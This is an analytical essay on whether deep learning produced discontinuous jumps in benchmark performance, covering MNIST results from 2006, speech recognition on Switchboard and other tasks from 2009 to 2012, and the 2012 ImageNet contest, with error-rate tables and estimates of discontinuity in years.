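The deep belief network of Hinton and colleagues, which had 1.7 million weights, misclassified 1.25 percent of the MNIST test digits after about a week of training. For comparison, they listed error rates of 1.4 percent for a support vector machine and 1.51 percent for an ordinary network trained by backpropagation alone.

All three numbers are for the version of the task that allows no built-in knowledge of images, which Hinton and colleagues call "permutation-invariant". If someone scrambled the 784 pixels of every digit in the same fixed way, these methods would do exactly as well. A convolutional network would lose its advantage, because the pixels in each small patch would no longer come from the same part of the image. The restriction makes sense as a test of general learning ability, since plenty of data has no known layout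 to exploit. But a bank has no reason to accept it in a system for reading checks, and the same table of results includes the 2003 convolutional network, which had an error rate of 0.4 percent.

### Fifteen digits in ten thousand

The deep belief network made 125 errors on the 10,000 test digits and the SVM made about 140, but another sample of the same size would have given different counts. If the two counts varied independently, the standard error of their difference would be about √(125 + 140), or 16 errors. The gap of 15 is less than one standard error, and researchers usually require two before they call a difference statistically significant.

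That calculation is a little too strict, because both methods were tested on the same digits, and an unusually messy sample would raise both error counts. The uncertainty in the gap depends on how many digits only one method gets wrong. If the methods have c errors in common, there are 265 − 2c such digits, and the standard error is about √(265 − 2c). For a gap of 15 to reach two standard errors, the SVM would have to repeat at least 105 of the network's 125 errors, which seems a lot for two such different methods.

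Hinton and colleagues also left the network running for six more weeks to see whether more training would help. By then the test error was drifting between 1.12 and 1.31 percent. That range amounts to 19 digits, which is more than the network's lead over the SVM, but all of it lies below the SVM's 1.4 percent. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou later examined twenty-five years of MNIST results using 50,000 test digits that the benchmark's makers had never released. They found that the usual error rates were slightly off but the ranking of methods was broadly reliable, which they credited to the practice of comparing methods on the same digits. The deep belief network was therefore probably the better classifier, though its lead was too small to measure well.

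In 1998 the best network trained with ordinary backpropagation under these rules had an error rate of 2.95 percent. By 2005 researchers had brought similar networks down to 1.51 percent, mainly by changing the error function and penalising large weights. Improvements to ordinary training had therefore removed 144 errors per ten thousand digits, and the deep belief network removed another 26.

### Two record lines

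*THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists published results that show how the record changed under both sets of rules. The list gives no date for the SVM's 1.4 percent, but *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines* (Burges and Schölkopf, 1996) reported the same figure for 10,000 test digits. Those digits were probably an earlier version of the MNIST set, centred differently.

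| Year | Record without image geometry (%) | Record by any method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.4 (SVM) | |
| 1998 | 1.4 | 0.70 (several convolutional networks combined, distorted digits) |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 0.56 (SVM, shifted digits) |
| 2003 | 1.4 | 0.40 (convolutional network, distorted digits) |
| 2006 | 1.2 (pretrained deep network) | 0.39 (convolutional network with pretrained first layer, distorted digits) |
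| 2007 | 1.0 (pretrained deep network) | 0.39 |
| 2009 | 1.0 | 0.39 |

The 1.2 percent for 2006 comes from Hinton and Salakhutdinov, who pretrained a network with the same hidden layers and then fine-tuned it by backpropagation. In a December 2007 talk, LeCun credited Hinton's pretrained network with 0.95 percent, but neither 2006 paper reports a figure that low for it.

Counting all methods, the record error rate improved very little in 2006. It fell from 0.70 percent in 1998 to 0.40 percent in 2003, or 0.06 percentage points a year, and then by 0.01 points over the next three years. The discontinuity formula gives 0.01 ÷ 0.06 − 3, or about −2.8 years, which means the new record came about 2.8 years later than the earlier trend predicted. Logarithmic and inverse scales give nearly the same answer. Ranzato and colleagues, who set the record, acknowledged that 0.39 percent was not statistically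 different from 0.40.

The unexpected drop on this trend line came in 2003. *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines* (DeCoste and Schölkopf, 2002) had just reported the lowest error so far, 0.56 percent. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt then reached 0.40 percent in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, using a small convolutional network and ordinary backpropagation. At the earlier rate of 0.035 points a year, that fall would have taken 4.6 years instead of one, so it was a discontinuity of 3.6 years. Simard and his colleagues enlarged their training data by shifting each pixel of a digit by a random amount, smoothed so that neighbouring pixels moved together, which imitates the wobble of a writer's hand. The same distortions cut the error of an ordinary network with one hidden layer from 1.6 to 0.7 percent. That is 90 fewer errors per ten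 thousand digits, more than three times the gap between the deep belief network and the best ordinary one.

Hinton and colleagues had not tried training on distorted digits, partly because their fine-tuning was too slow, and they saw no obvious reason why their model could not share weights across the image as convolutional networks do. Ranzato and colleagues combined pretraining with both techniques and found that pretraining helped a little each time. It lowered the error rate from 1.01 percent to 0.89 with 20,000 training digits, and from 0.70 to 0.60 with 60,000. When distorted digits were added to the 60,000, the gain from pretraining was the same. But pretrained networks did not have the lowest error rate, even among methods that used no distorted training digits. An elaborate nearest-neighbour method, which stretches stored digits to fit the new one, reached 0.52 percent in 2007, and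 the best pretrained convolutional network on the list of LeCun and colleagues was at 0.53 two years later.

Among methods that didn't use image geometry, the record had stood at 1.4 percent since 1996, so the past rate of progress is zero and any improvement counts as infinitely many years. Allowing for rounding gives a more sensible estimate. A published 1.4 could be anything from 1.35 to 1.45, so the record might have fallen by up to 0.1 points between the SVM results of 1996 and 2002, or 0.017 points a year. At that rate, the fall from 1.35 to 1.2 percent in 2006 was nine years of progress in four, a discontinuity of 5 years. The fall from 1.2 to 1.0 percent in 2007 was twelve years of progress in one, a discontinuity of 11 years, which AI Impacts would class as moderate. By then the best method misclassified 40 fewer digits than the SVM, a gap of about two and a half standard errors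 even on the harsher calculation, so chance is no longer a good explanation.

There was a jump, then, on the restricted task. It looks so big when measured in years of progress because the SVM record had hardly moved. Neural networks, however, had been improving, with their error rate falling from 2.95 percent in 1998 to 1.6 in 2003 and 1.51 in 2005, or about 0.2 points a year. The 1.25 percent of 2006 was only about three months ahead of that trend, though it was nearly five years ahead of the slower trend from 2003 to 2005. Over the longer period, neural networks started far behind SVMs, gained on them for eight years, and passed them in 2006, which fits gradual catching up better than a sudden jump.

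Shallow methods also remained competitive. In 2009, a method that combines many tests of single pixels, with no trained layers between them and the answer, reached an error rate of 1.26 percent under the same restriction. It misclassified one more digit than the original deep belief network.

### Compression, retrieval and language

Deep networks had a larger advantage when the task was to compress data. On MNIST, Hinton and Salakhutdinov's deep autoencoder had less than a quarter of the reconstruction error of principal components analysis. On their artificial curves, the autoencoder had an average squared error of 1.44 with a code of six numbers, while principal components analysis had an error of 5.90 even with eighteen. The gap was much narrower on small images of faces, where the autoencoder's error was 126, about 7 percent lower than the 135 for principal components analysis.

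They also tried document retrieval, on 804,414 newswire stories. They described each story by how often each of the 2,000 most common word stems appeared in it, and trained an autoencoder on half of the stories to compress those 2,000 numbers into a code of ten numbers. For each story in the other half, they looked up the stories with the most similar codes and counted how many were on the same subject. The autoencoder clearly beat latent semantic analysis, a well-known retrieval method based on principal components analysis.

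These comparisons are weak because principal components analysis is a linear method. The pixels of a curve depend on its defining points in a highly nonlinear way, so a nonlinear method ought to do better. Showing that depth helps requires comparing deep autoencoders with shallow ones, which Hinton and Salakhutdinov also did. With the same number of weights, the deep ones could achieve lower errors on test data, but the advantage disappeared as the number of weights grew. There was also no established record for compressing digits into thirty numbers, so the discontinuity formula can't be applied.

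Erhan and colleagues wrote that deep methods outperformed comparable shallow ones, citing two papers from 2008 for language and two from 2007 for retrieval, but they did not give the margins. Not all of this work is evidence for layer-wise pretraining. In one of the language papers, Weston and colleagues attached an unsupervised task to the layers while training the network on labels, a method that Erhan and colleagues describe as an alternative to the 2006 approach.

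### Harder images

MNIST may have been too easy to show what depth could do. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures*, Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) noted that many methods already did well on it, and they added seven new tasks to a cut-down version of the original. In four of these, the program has to read digits that are either rotated, set against random pixels, set against a patch of a photograph, or both rotated and set against a photograph. In two others it has to decide whether a rectangle is taller than it is wide, and in the last, whether a white shape is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes.

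Most of the training sets had 10,000 images. The test sets had 50,000, so chance affects these results less than those on MNIST. Both deep networks had three hidden layers, one pretrained with RBMs and the other with autoencoders. The table gives their error rates and those of an SVM and a network with a single hidden layer pretrained as an RBM.

| Task | SVM | One pretrained layer | Deep belief network | Stacked autoencoders |
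|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 3.03 | 3.94 | 3.11 | 3.46 |
| Rotated digits | 11.11 | 14.69 | 10.30 | 10.30 |
| Digits on random pixels | 14.58 | 9.80 | 6.73 | 11.28 |
| Digits on photographs | 22.61 | 16.15 | 16.31 | 23.00 |
| Rotated digits on photographs | 55.18 | 52.21 | 47.39 | 51.93 |
| Rectangles | 2.15 | 4.71 | 2.60 | 2.41 |
| Rectangles cut from photographs | 24.04 | 23.69 | 22.50 | 24.05 |
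| Convex shapes | 19.13 | 19.92 | 18.63 | 18.41 |

The figures for the two rotated sets are corrected values. The Montreal group found a fault in how it had generated those images and later replaced both the data and the results. In the original paper, the SVM had performed best on rotated digits.

The deep belief network beat the SVM on six of the eight tasks, although its lead on convex shapes was within the margin of error. On digits against a background of random pixels, it made less than half as many errors as the SVM, the best single result for deep networks in this period. It lost on plain rectangles and did no better than the SVM on plain digits. The comparison was fair to the SVM, because Larochelle and colleagues searched its settings thoroughly and let it train on extra images that the networks used only for choosing settings. They could try only 50 to 150 combinations of settings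 for each deep network, because training with a single combination could take more than a day.

These results are better evidence for a sudden jump than anything on MNIST, but the tasks were new, so there were no earlier results to compare them with. In a further experiment, Larochelle and colleagues varied the background noise from pixels that were independent of each other to pixels that resembled their neighbours, as those in photographs do. As the resemblance grew, all the methods got worse and the deep networks' lead shrank, a finding the group called "preoccupying".

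The group then tried NORB, a set of stereo photographs of toys in varying light and against cluttered backgrounds. The full-size images required deep networks too big for the computer's memory. On shrunken images, the deep belief network had an error rate of 51.6 percent and the stacked autoencoders 48.0, compared with 43.6 for the SVM and 43.2 for an ordinary network with one hidden layer. These trials were only preliminary, but a convolutional network had already reached an error rate of 7.8 percent on similar cluttered stereo images.

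### Making deep networks trainable

A defender of the 2006 breakthrough could accept these numbers but argue that they measure the wrong thing. A graph of record results shows only the best result at each date, so a new kind of model can go from useless to nearly as good as its rivals without changing the graph.

The results of Larochelle and colleagues support this reply. They allowed the single layer of the shallow pretrained network to be much wider than the layers of the deep belief network, so that both networks had similar numbers of weights. The deep belief network still made 5 to 45 percent fewer errors on seven of the eight tasks, and about as many on the eighth. Extra layers had become useful, at least in networks with no built-in knowledge of images, whereas a second hidden layer had hardly helped ordinary networks without pretraining on MNIST. Hinton and colleagues list error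 rates of 1.53 percent for the best of those networks with one hidden layer and 1.51 percent for the best with two.

That last condition limits the claim a good deal. In August 2006, a few weeks after the Science paper came out, LeCun (2006) told an audience that backpropagation could already train deep networks "reasonably well", and better still if they had some structure, as convolutional networks do. When his slides asked whether researchers had solved the problem of training deep networks in general, including deep belief networks, he answered "NO!" Hinton and Salakhutdinov wrote that it had been obvious since the 1980s that backpropagation would work well in deep autoencoders, given fast enough computers, enough data and good starting weights. Pretraining supplied only the starting weights, and MNIST turned out not to require them. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) reached 0.35 percent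 error on it with plain backpropagation in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*.

The new ability was therefore limited to training deep networks that had no structure designed for images, on the computers of 2006 and with modest amounts of labelled data. AI Impacts would expect an important new ability to produce a jump in an older, broader measure, but on MNIST, at least, this one had not done so by the end of 2009.

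## Did speech recognition jump between 2009 and 2012?

Speech recognition was the first large practical task on which pretrained deep networks beat the established method. Between 2009 and 2012, groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced one part of their speech recognisers with a deep network. The new systems made up to a third fewer errors than conventional systems trained on the same data. On the best-documented benchmark, however, a conventional system trained on more than six times as much data was already almost as accurate. The size of the jump therefore depends on which conventional system is the baseline and how fast the field had been improving before.

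### The part the network replaced

Speech recognisers in the 2000s split a recording into overlapping 25-millisecond frames, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. They reduced each frame to about 39 numbers describing the sound's energy at different frequencies and how quickly that energy was changing.

A hidden Markov model then modelled the order of the sounds. It treats speech as a chain of hidden states, usually three for each phone (a basic speech sound), for its beginning, middle and end. From one frame to the next, the chain either stays in the same state or moves on, each with some probability. The "a" in "cat" sounds different from the "a" in "man", so large systems had separate states for the same phone depending on the phones around it, and merged those that were nearly alike, which left hundreds or thousands of states. A language model supplied the probability of each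 sequence of words, and a search program looked for the words that best fitted the whole recording.

The recogniser also had to judge how well each frame matched each state. The standard tool for this was a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves:

p(x | s) = c₁N₁(x) + c₂N₂(x) + … + cₘNₘ(x)

Here x stands for the numbers describing the frame and s for the state. Each N is a bell curve with its own centre and widths, and the weights c₁ … cₘ add up to 1. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton argue in *Acoustic Modeling using Deep Belief Networks* that this arrangement is weak because a single bell curve has to account for the whole frame. If a sound can have any of 20 patterns at low frequencies and, independently, any of 30 at high frequencies, the mixture needs 20 × 30 = 600 curves to cover every combination. A model that can combine several causes at once needs only 20 + 30 = 50 components.

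The deep network took the place of the Gaussian mixture and left the rest of the recogniser alone. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, describe how the parts fit together. The network's input was typically 11 frames in a row, and its output was a probability for every state at the middle frame. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, so the program divides by how common the state is:

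p(x | s) ∝ p(s | x) ÷ p(s)

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to a state that makes up 30 percent of all frames, and 0.3 to a state that makes up 5 percent. Dividing each probability by the state's share of frames gives 2 and 6, so the rarer state is the better match for the sound. The new method needed a conventional recogniser to supply its training labels, by marking the most likely state for every frame of the training recordings.

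Researchers first combined neural networks with hidden Markov models for speech recognition around 1990, as Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012) recount in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. The gains on large tasks were small. Around 1999, many of these researchers began instead to use a network to supply extra input to the Gaussian mixtures. By 2009, many leading recognisers used a neural network in this way.

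The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken

In an evaluation on telephone speech by the US standards agency, NIST (2000), the best single system had a word error rate of 25.4 percent. That rate is the sum of the words it mistook for other words (15.2 percent), left out (7.7 percent) and added (2.5 percent).

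### From phones to spoken searches

The first success was on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences in which a program has to identify the phones but not the words. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton tested pretrained networks on 24 speakers after training them on 462 others. Their best network had a phone error rate of 23.0 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for the best earlier method. Mohamed and colleagues later reported 20.7 percent after giving the network less heavily processed sound, with 40 frequency bands in place of the usual compressed summary. *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* reported 20.5 percent using a different first layer.

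Gaussian mixtures improved on TIMIT at about the same time. Tara Sainath and colleagues applied techniques from large recognisers to the task, and their gain was similar to that of the first deep networks. Hinton and colleagues list the resulting error rate as 21.7 percent, while Mohamed and colleagues list it as 22.7, so the deep network with a 20.7 percent error rate was ahead by one or two points. Results on TIMIT are a poor guide to larger tasks, as the 2012 review acknowledges.

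Dahl and his co-authors at Microsoft applied the method to a commercial product, Bing's mobile voice search. People asked for businesses and places in phrases averaging about two words, often with traffic or music in the background. The training set was 24 hours of these requests. Because a search with one wrong word usually fails, the researchers measured the share of requests that the system transcribed entirely correctly. Their 65,000-word vocabulary did not cover 6 percent of the requests, so the highest possible score was 94 percent.

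The best Gaussian-mixture system got 63.8 percent of the test requests right, and the deep network got 69.6 percent. The network therefore failed on 16 percent fewer requests, a difference too large to be due to chance. Training the network took about four days on a graphics processor, a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and would have taken about three months without one.

Adding layers accounted for less than half of the improvement over the Gaussian-mixture system. On the requests the group used to choose settings, that system scored 65.5 percent, a network with one hidden layer scored 68.1, and one with five hidden layers scored 70.3. Better training labels and a little more tuning raised the five-layer network's score to 71.7.

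The network's prediction target mattered more than any other design choice. Most early speech networks predicted the states of phones without regard to neighbouring phones. When Dahl and colleagues trained a one-layer network this way, it scored 59.3 percent, well below the Gaussian mixtures. The same network scored 68.1 percent when it predicted the context-dependent states that conventional systems already used. Depth did not contribute to this gain of almost nine points, since the network had one layer in both cases.

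### Switchboard

Bing's recordings were private, so other groups could not test their systems on them. Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations between strangers, allowed a stricter comparison. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) trained a network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each on 309 hours of these calls. The network cut the word error rate on a 2003 test set by about a third, from 27.4 percent with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5 percent.

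Depth contributed far more here than on Bing searches. A network with one very wide hidden layer and about as many weights as the deep network had an error rate of 25.7 percent, only 1.7 points lower than the Gaussian mixtures. Using seven hidden layers reduced the error rate to 19.6 percent, and improving the training labels and removing weak connections reduced it by another 1.1 points. Pretraining accounted for less than one point.

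Google and IBM reported gains on other tasks. Hinton and colleagues compiled the results in 2012. The table gives word error rates, except for Bing, where it gives the share of requests with any error. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Task | Hours of training data | Deep network (%) | Gaussian mixtures, same data (%) | Gaussian mixtures, more data (%) | Errors removed by the network |
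|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2003 test | 309 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) | 32% (same data) |
| Switchboard, 2000 test | 309 | 16.1 | 23.6 | 17.1 (2,000 hours) | 32% (same data) |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5 | 18.8 | | 7% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4 | 36.2 | | 16% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 12.3 | | 16.0 (far more than 5,870 hours) | 23% (more data) |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6 | 52.3 | | 9% |

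The network made fewer errors than the baseline on all five tasks, so a lucky result on one benchmark is an unlikely explanation. But it cut errors by a third on Switchboard, the largest reduction of the five, and by only about one in fourteen on broadcast news. IBM's broadcast news baseline was highly refined and adjusted to each speaker, while the Switchboard baseline, a Gaussian-mixture system trained on 309 hours of speech, did not adjust to speakers. The difference in baseline strength may explain some of the gap between the two results.

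### The same data or the best system?

In the Switchboard rows, the network trained on 309 hours of recordings had an error rate 8.9 points lower on the 2003 test than Gaussian mixtures trained on the same recordings, but only 0.1 points lower than Gaussian mixtures trained on 2,000 hours. On the 2000 test, the differences were 7.5 points and 1 point.

Comparing systems trained on the same data is the right way to find out whether the new method is better. Even the comparison with the 2,000-hour system reflects well on the network, because the older system adapted to each speaker, processed the recordings several times and combined the outputs of several versions, while the network did none of this. However, the network's language model did learn from transcripts of the 2,000-hour collection.

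But whether speech recognition jumped depends on the best results anyone could get, and on Switchboard those had hardly changed. The 2,000-hour system may not have been the best conventional system. If it wasn't, the network's lead over the record was even smaller, or there was no lead.

It was fair to give the old method more data, because its ability to train on that much was a real strength in 2011. Training a Gaussian mixture is easy to divide among hundreds of computers, while a deep network had to be trained step by step on a single machine. Dahl and colleagues estimated that a network would need about 50 days to learn from 2,000 hours of speech on one graphics processor. But the network needed less than a sixth of the recordings to match the old method's accuracy, which mattered most for languages and products with few transcribed recordings.

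The older method sometimes did worse than a neural network even when it had more training data. Google's existing recogniser for voice input was trained on much more than the network's 5,870 hours, but the network made 23 percent fewer errors on recordings from the live service. On Bing searches, an earlier conventional system was trained on 130 hours of transcribed requests and about 2,000 hours that users had confirmed by clicking on a result. It got 62.9 percent right, compared with 69.6 percent for the network trained on 24 hours, though Dahl and colleagues caution that the two set-ups may have differed in other ways.

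In IBM's experiments on broadcast news, by contrast, the benefit of using a deep network to supply the input to Gaussian mixtures shrank as the training data grew. With 50 hours of data, this method lowered the error rate by 1.3 points, from 18.8 to 17.5 percent. With 430 hours, it lowered the rate by half a point, from 16.0 to 15.5 percent. Google's result is the best evidence that deep networks improved on the strongest system available for a task, though Switchboard best shows that the improvement could be close to zero.

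### Had progress stopped before 2009?

In 2010 some observers thought speech recognition had stopped improving years earlier. In *Rest in Peas*, Fortner (2010) wrote that its accuracy "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80 percent, and that more data and computing power had made no difference since. The US defence research agency DARPA had stopped funding work on conversational speech, and he wrote that none of Microsoft's speech projects still aimed for human accuracy. The essay appeared in the spring of 2010, and that September Dahl and his colleagues at Microsoft submitted their paper on Bing voice search.

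The well-known programmer Jeff Atwood repeated the 80 percent figure in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, in the trade magazine Speech Technology, called the essay "poorly informed" and compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot fly to the moon. This is a fair defence of the technology's usefulness, but it does not address the claim that accuracy had stopped improving.

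The results from 2002 to 2004 answer it, at least for those years. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests of English telephone speech in 2002, 2003 and October 2004, whereas Fortner thought the last one was in 2002. Under EARS, a large research programme funded by DARPA, the American company BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI cut their word error rate on telephone speech by 51 percent between May 2002 and September 2004, according to Adda, Colthurst and colleagues (2006). In the last year alone they cut it by 22.8 percent, to 13.5 percent on the programme's own test set, as Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues report in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*.

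IBM made similar progress independently. In *The IBM 2004 Conversational Telephony System for Rich Transcription*, Soltau, Kingsbury and colleagues describe a system that made about 21 percent fewer errors on the 2003 test than the previous year's best. They credit several changes to the model and 2,100 hours of training recordings. So Fortner was wrong that accuracy had levelled off in 2001, and probably also wrong that more data had stopped helping.

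He had better evidence for the second half of the decade. From 2005, these NIST speech evaluations covered only meetings, so there was no longer a common yearly test of telephone conversations. Fortner cites a 2006 check by Carnegie Mellon University that found no change. Atwood's article includes a small piece of evidence that dictation software did improve. In 2004, Mike Bliss read a poem to his software and got back something close to nonsense. When he tried again in 2008, after five minutes of training the software to his voice, it got all but two words right. This was only one poem, though, and dictation by a familiar speaker is much easier to recognize than a telephone call between strangers. There are few Switchboard results from the years just before deep networks arrived, and that lack of results doesn't show that progress had stopped.

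### The jump in years

That gap matters because the size of a discontinuity depends on the earlier rate of progress. The BBN and LIMSI results are reported as percentage cuts in error rate, so a logarithmic scale suits them. A fall of 51 percent in 28 months is about 26 percent a year. At that pace, the network's gain over Gaussian mixtures trained on the same data equals only 1.3 years of progress.

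But error rates could not have kept falling by 26 percent a year. At that pace, a system with an error rate of 17.1 percent in 2004 would have reached about 2 percent by 2011. Professional transcribers get about 5.9 percent of the words on Switchboard wrong, according to *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). Progress must have slowed at some point after 2004, though nobody measured by how much.

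The table shows how much this matters, using the 2000 test set. The first pace comes from real results, and the other two are assumptions.

| Earlier fall in errors | Gain over Gaussian mixtures with the same data (23.6 to 16.1%) | Gain over Gaussian mixtures with 2,000 hours (17.1 to 16.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 26% a year, as in 2002–2004 | 1.3 years | 0.2 years |
| 5% a year | 7.5 years | 1.2 years |
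| 1% a year | 38 years | 6.0 years |

The figures in the last column are upper limits, because the formula also subtracts the time that passed between the older system and the network. Compared with the 2,000-hour system, the network could have been a ten-year discontinuity only if errors had been falling by less than 0.6 percent a year. The 2011 Switchboard result was therefore probably not even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

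The improvement in the same-data comparison equals more than ten years of earlier progress if error rates had been falling by less than about 4 percent a year, which is quite possible for the late 2000s. But it would not be a jump in the best error rate achieved, because Seide and colleagues built the 27.4 percent system themselves as a reference point, and better systems already existed.

Google's result is harder to compare with earlier progress. Its 23 percent cut in a production system's error rate could equal anything from about ten months of progress at the 2002–2004 pace to 26 years at 1 percent a year. The review gives no earlier error rates for the same service, and error rates on telephone conversations are a poor substitute for those on short spoken requests to a phone. The comparison tables for TIMIT list earlier error rates without dates, so they show the size of the gain but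 not how long a similar gain used to take.

Deep networks kept improving after they caught up. By 2014 they were central to nearly all leading recognisers, according to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014). In 2016 Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8 percent on the Switchboard test set from 2000, compared with 16.1 percent for the 2011 network. The error rate therefore fell by about 18 percent a year for five years, which was slower than BBN and LIMSI's progress from 2002 to 2004 but lasted more than twice as long.

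People who worked on these systems disagreed about how the change ranked in the history of the field. In the talk *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) said deep networks had by then reduced Switchboard errors by over 40 percent from a conventional speaker-independent baseline, and called this "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in speech recognition. The 51 percent cut in errors from 2002 to 2004 was larger, but it came from many separate improvements and much new data, so it does not contradict his claim about a single technology. Hinton and colleagues, who had as much reason to think highly of deep networks, gave first place to the algorithm that made it possible to train hidden Markov models in the 1970s.

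## Did image recognition jump in 2012?

In October 2012 a deep network won the largest image recognition contest by almost ten percentage points. This win is the best-known candidate for a sudden jump, and *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that people commonly cite it as the trigger for the rise of deep learning. By AI Impacts' measure, it put the record three to six years ahead of its earlier trend, well short of the ten years needed for a moderate discontinuity. The winning error rate kept falling about as steeply for another three years, so 2012 looks more like the start of faster progress than a single step.

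### The contest and the winning network

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted into about 22,000 categories that correspond to English nouns. Its makers gathered the photographs from search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the right object. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the yearly contest they ran on part of this collection from 2010. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the programs then had to label at least 100,000 new ones. The organisers checked the reference labels for 1,500 of these test photographs by hand and found five errors.

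Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows several objects, so a program makes five guesses. The top-5 error rate is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong. Random guessing gives an error rate of 99.5 percent.

The first two winners used the standard method of the time. Their programs measured features that engineers had designed, such as the directions of edges in small patches of the image, summarised them in a long list of numbers, and passed the list to support vector machines. A team led by the electronics company NEC won in 2010 with an error rate of 28.2 percent, and Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8 percent. Nobody entered a deep network in either year.

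In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition with a convolutional network that became known as AlexNet. It had 60 million weights, about 35 times as many as the deep belief network of 2006, and learned directly from pixel colours, without layer-wise pretraining. Its error rate was 16.4 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using hand-designed features. The Toronto team also submitted a version trained on extra ImageNet photographs, which reached 15.3 percent. The organisers compare years using only entries trained on the supplied data, so the 16.4 percent result is the one comparable with earlier winners.

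AlexNet's lead over the runner-up was too large to be explained by chance. Of 100,000 photographs, it got about 9,750 more right. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated with 99.9 percent confidence that AlexNet's true error rate was between 16.0 and 16.8 percent and the runner-up's between 25.7 and 26.7 percent.

### Three to six years ahead of the trend

AI Impacts applied its discontinuity formula to the three winning error rates. On the raw scale, the record fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011 and by 9.4 between 2011 and 2012. The second drop equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate (9.4 ÷ 2.4). Subtracting the one year it took gives a discontinuity of 2.9 years. The table shows the same calculation for the other two scales and for the version with extra training data.

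| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Discontinuity at 16.4% | Discontinuity at 15.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 years | 4.9 years |
| Inverse | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 5.7 years | 7.1 years |

On the logarithmic scale, the old trend would have brought the winning error down to 16.4 percent at about the 2016 contest.

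On the raw scale, even a program that made no errors would have been a jump of 9.8 years (25.8 ÷ 2.4 − 1), which is less than ten.

A more serious problem is that the earlier trend consists of a single year-to-year difference. AI Impacts concedes that the shape of the curve before AlexNet is "entirely ambiguous". If the 2010 winner's error rate had been 27.2 percent instead of 28.2, the discontinuity on the inverse scale would have been 10.1 years. If it had been 26.6 percent, the discontinuity would have exceeded ten years on all three scales.

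The past rate could also have been much higher. Only eleven teams competed in 2010 and only four in 2011. The Xerox team came second in 2010 with an error rate of 33.6 percent, then won in 2011 with a rate 7.8 points lower. Compared with that pace, AlexNet was only about two months early.

The test also changed. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, including some, such as "New Zealand beach", that have no clear location within a picture. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable because the number of categories and images stayed about the same. But Xerox's error rate rose from 25.8 to 27.1 percent in 2012, and the best system with hand-designed features did slightly worse than the best one in 2011. The dog breeds may have made the task harder, in which case the comparison with 2011 understates AlexNet's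 gain.

The estimate of three to six years is therefore very uncertain. AlexNet was clearly much better than its competitors, but two earlier contests are too few to show how surprising that improvement was.

### A steeper slope after 2012

The contest continued until 2017, so the record is longer after AlexNet than before it. The table's winning errors up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues. Those for 2015 and 2017 come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the rounded 2016 figure comes from the organisers' final report by Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*. The last three columns are calculated from these errors.

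| Year | Winning top-5 error (%) | Fall in points | Share of errors removed | Fall in log₂ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | | | |
| 2011 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 9% | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 9.4 | 36% | 0.65 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 29% | 0.49 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 43% | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 3.1 | 47% | 0.91 |
| 2016 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 16% | 0.25 |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.42 |

In percentage points, the 2012 gain was nearly twice that of any other year, but on the logarithmic scale the gains in 2014 and 2015 were both larger. The winning error rate fell by 9 percent in 2011, 36 percent in 2012, and an average of 40 percent a year over the next three years. It then fell by about 21 percent a year until 2017, still more than twice the rate before AlexNet.

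If AlexNet had been a one-time improvement, the winning error rate would have gone back to falling by about 9 percent a year after 2012, reaching about 10.5 percent in 2017. The actual 2017 winner had an error rate of 2.25 percent.

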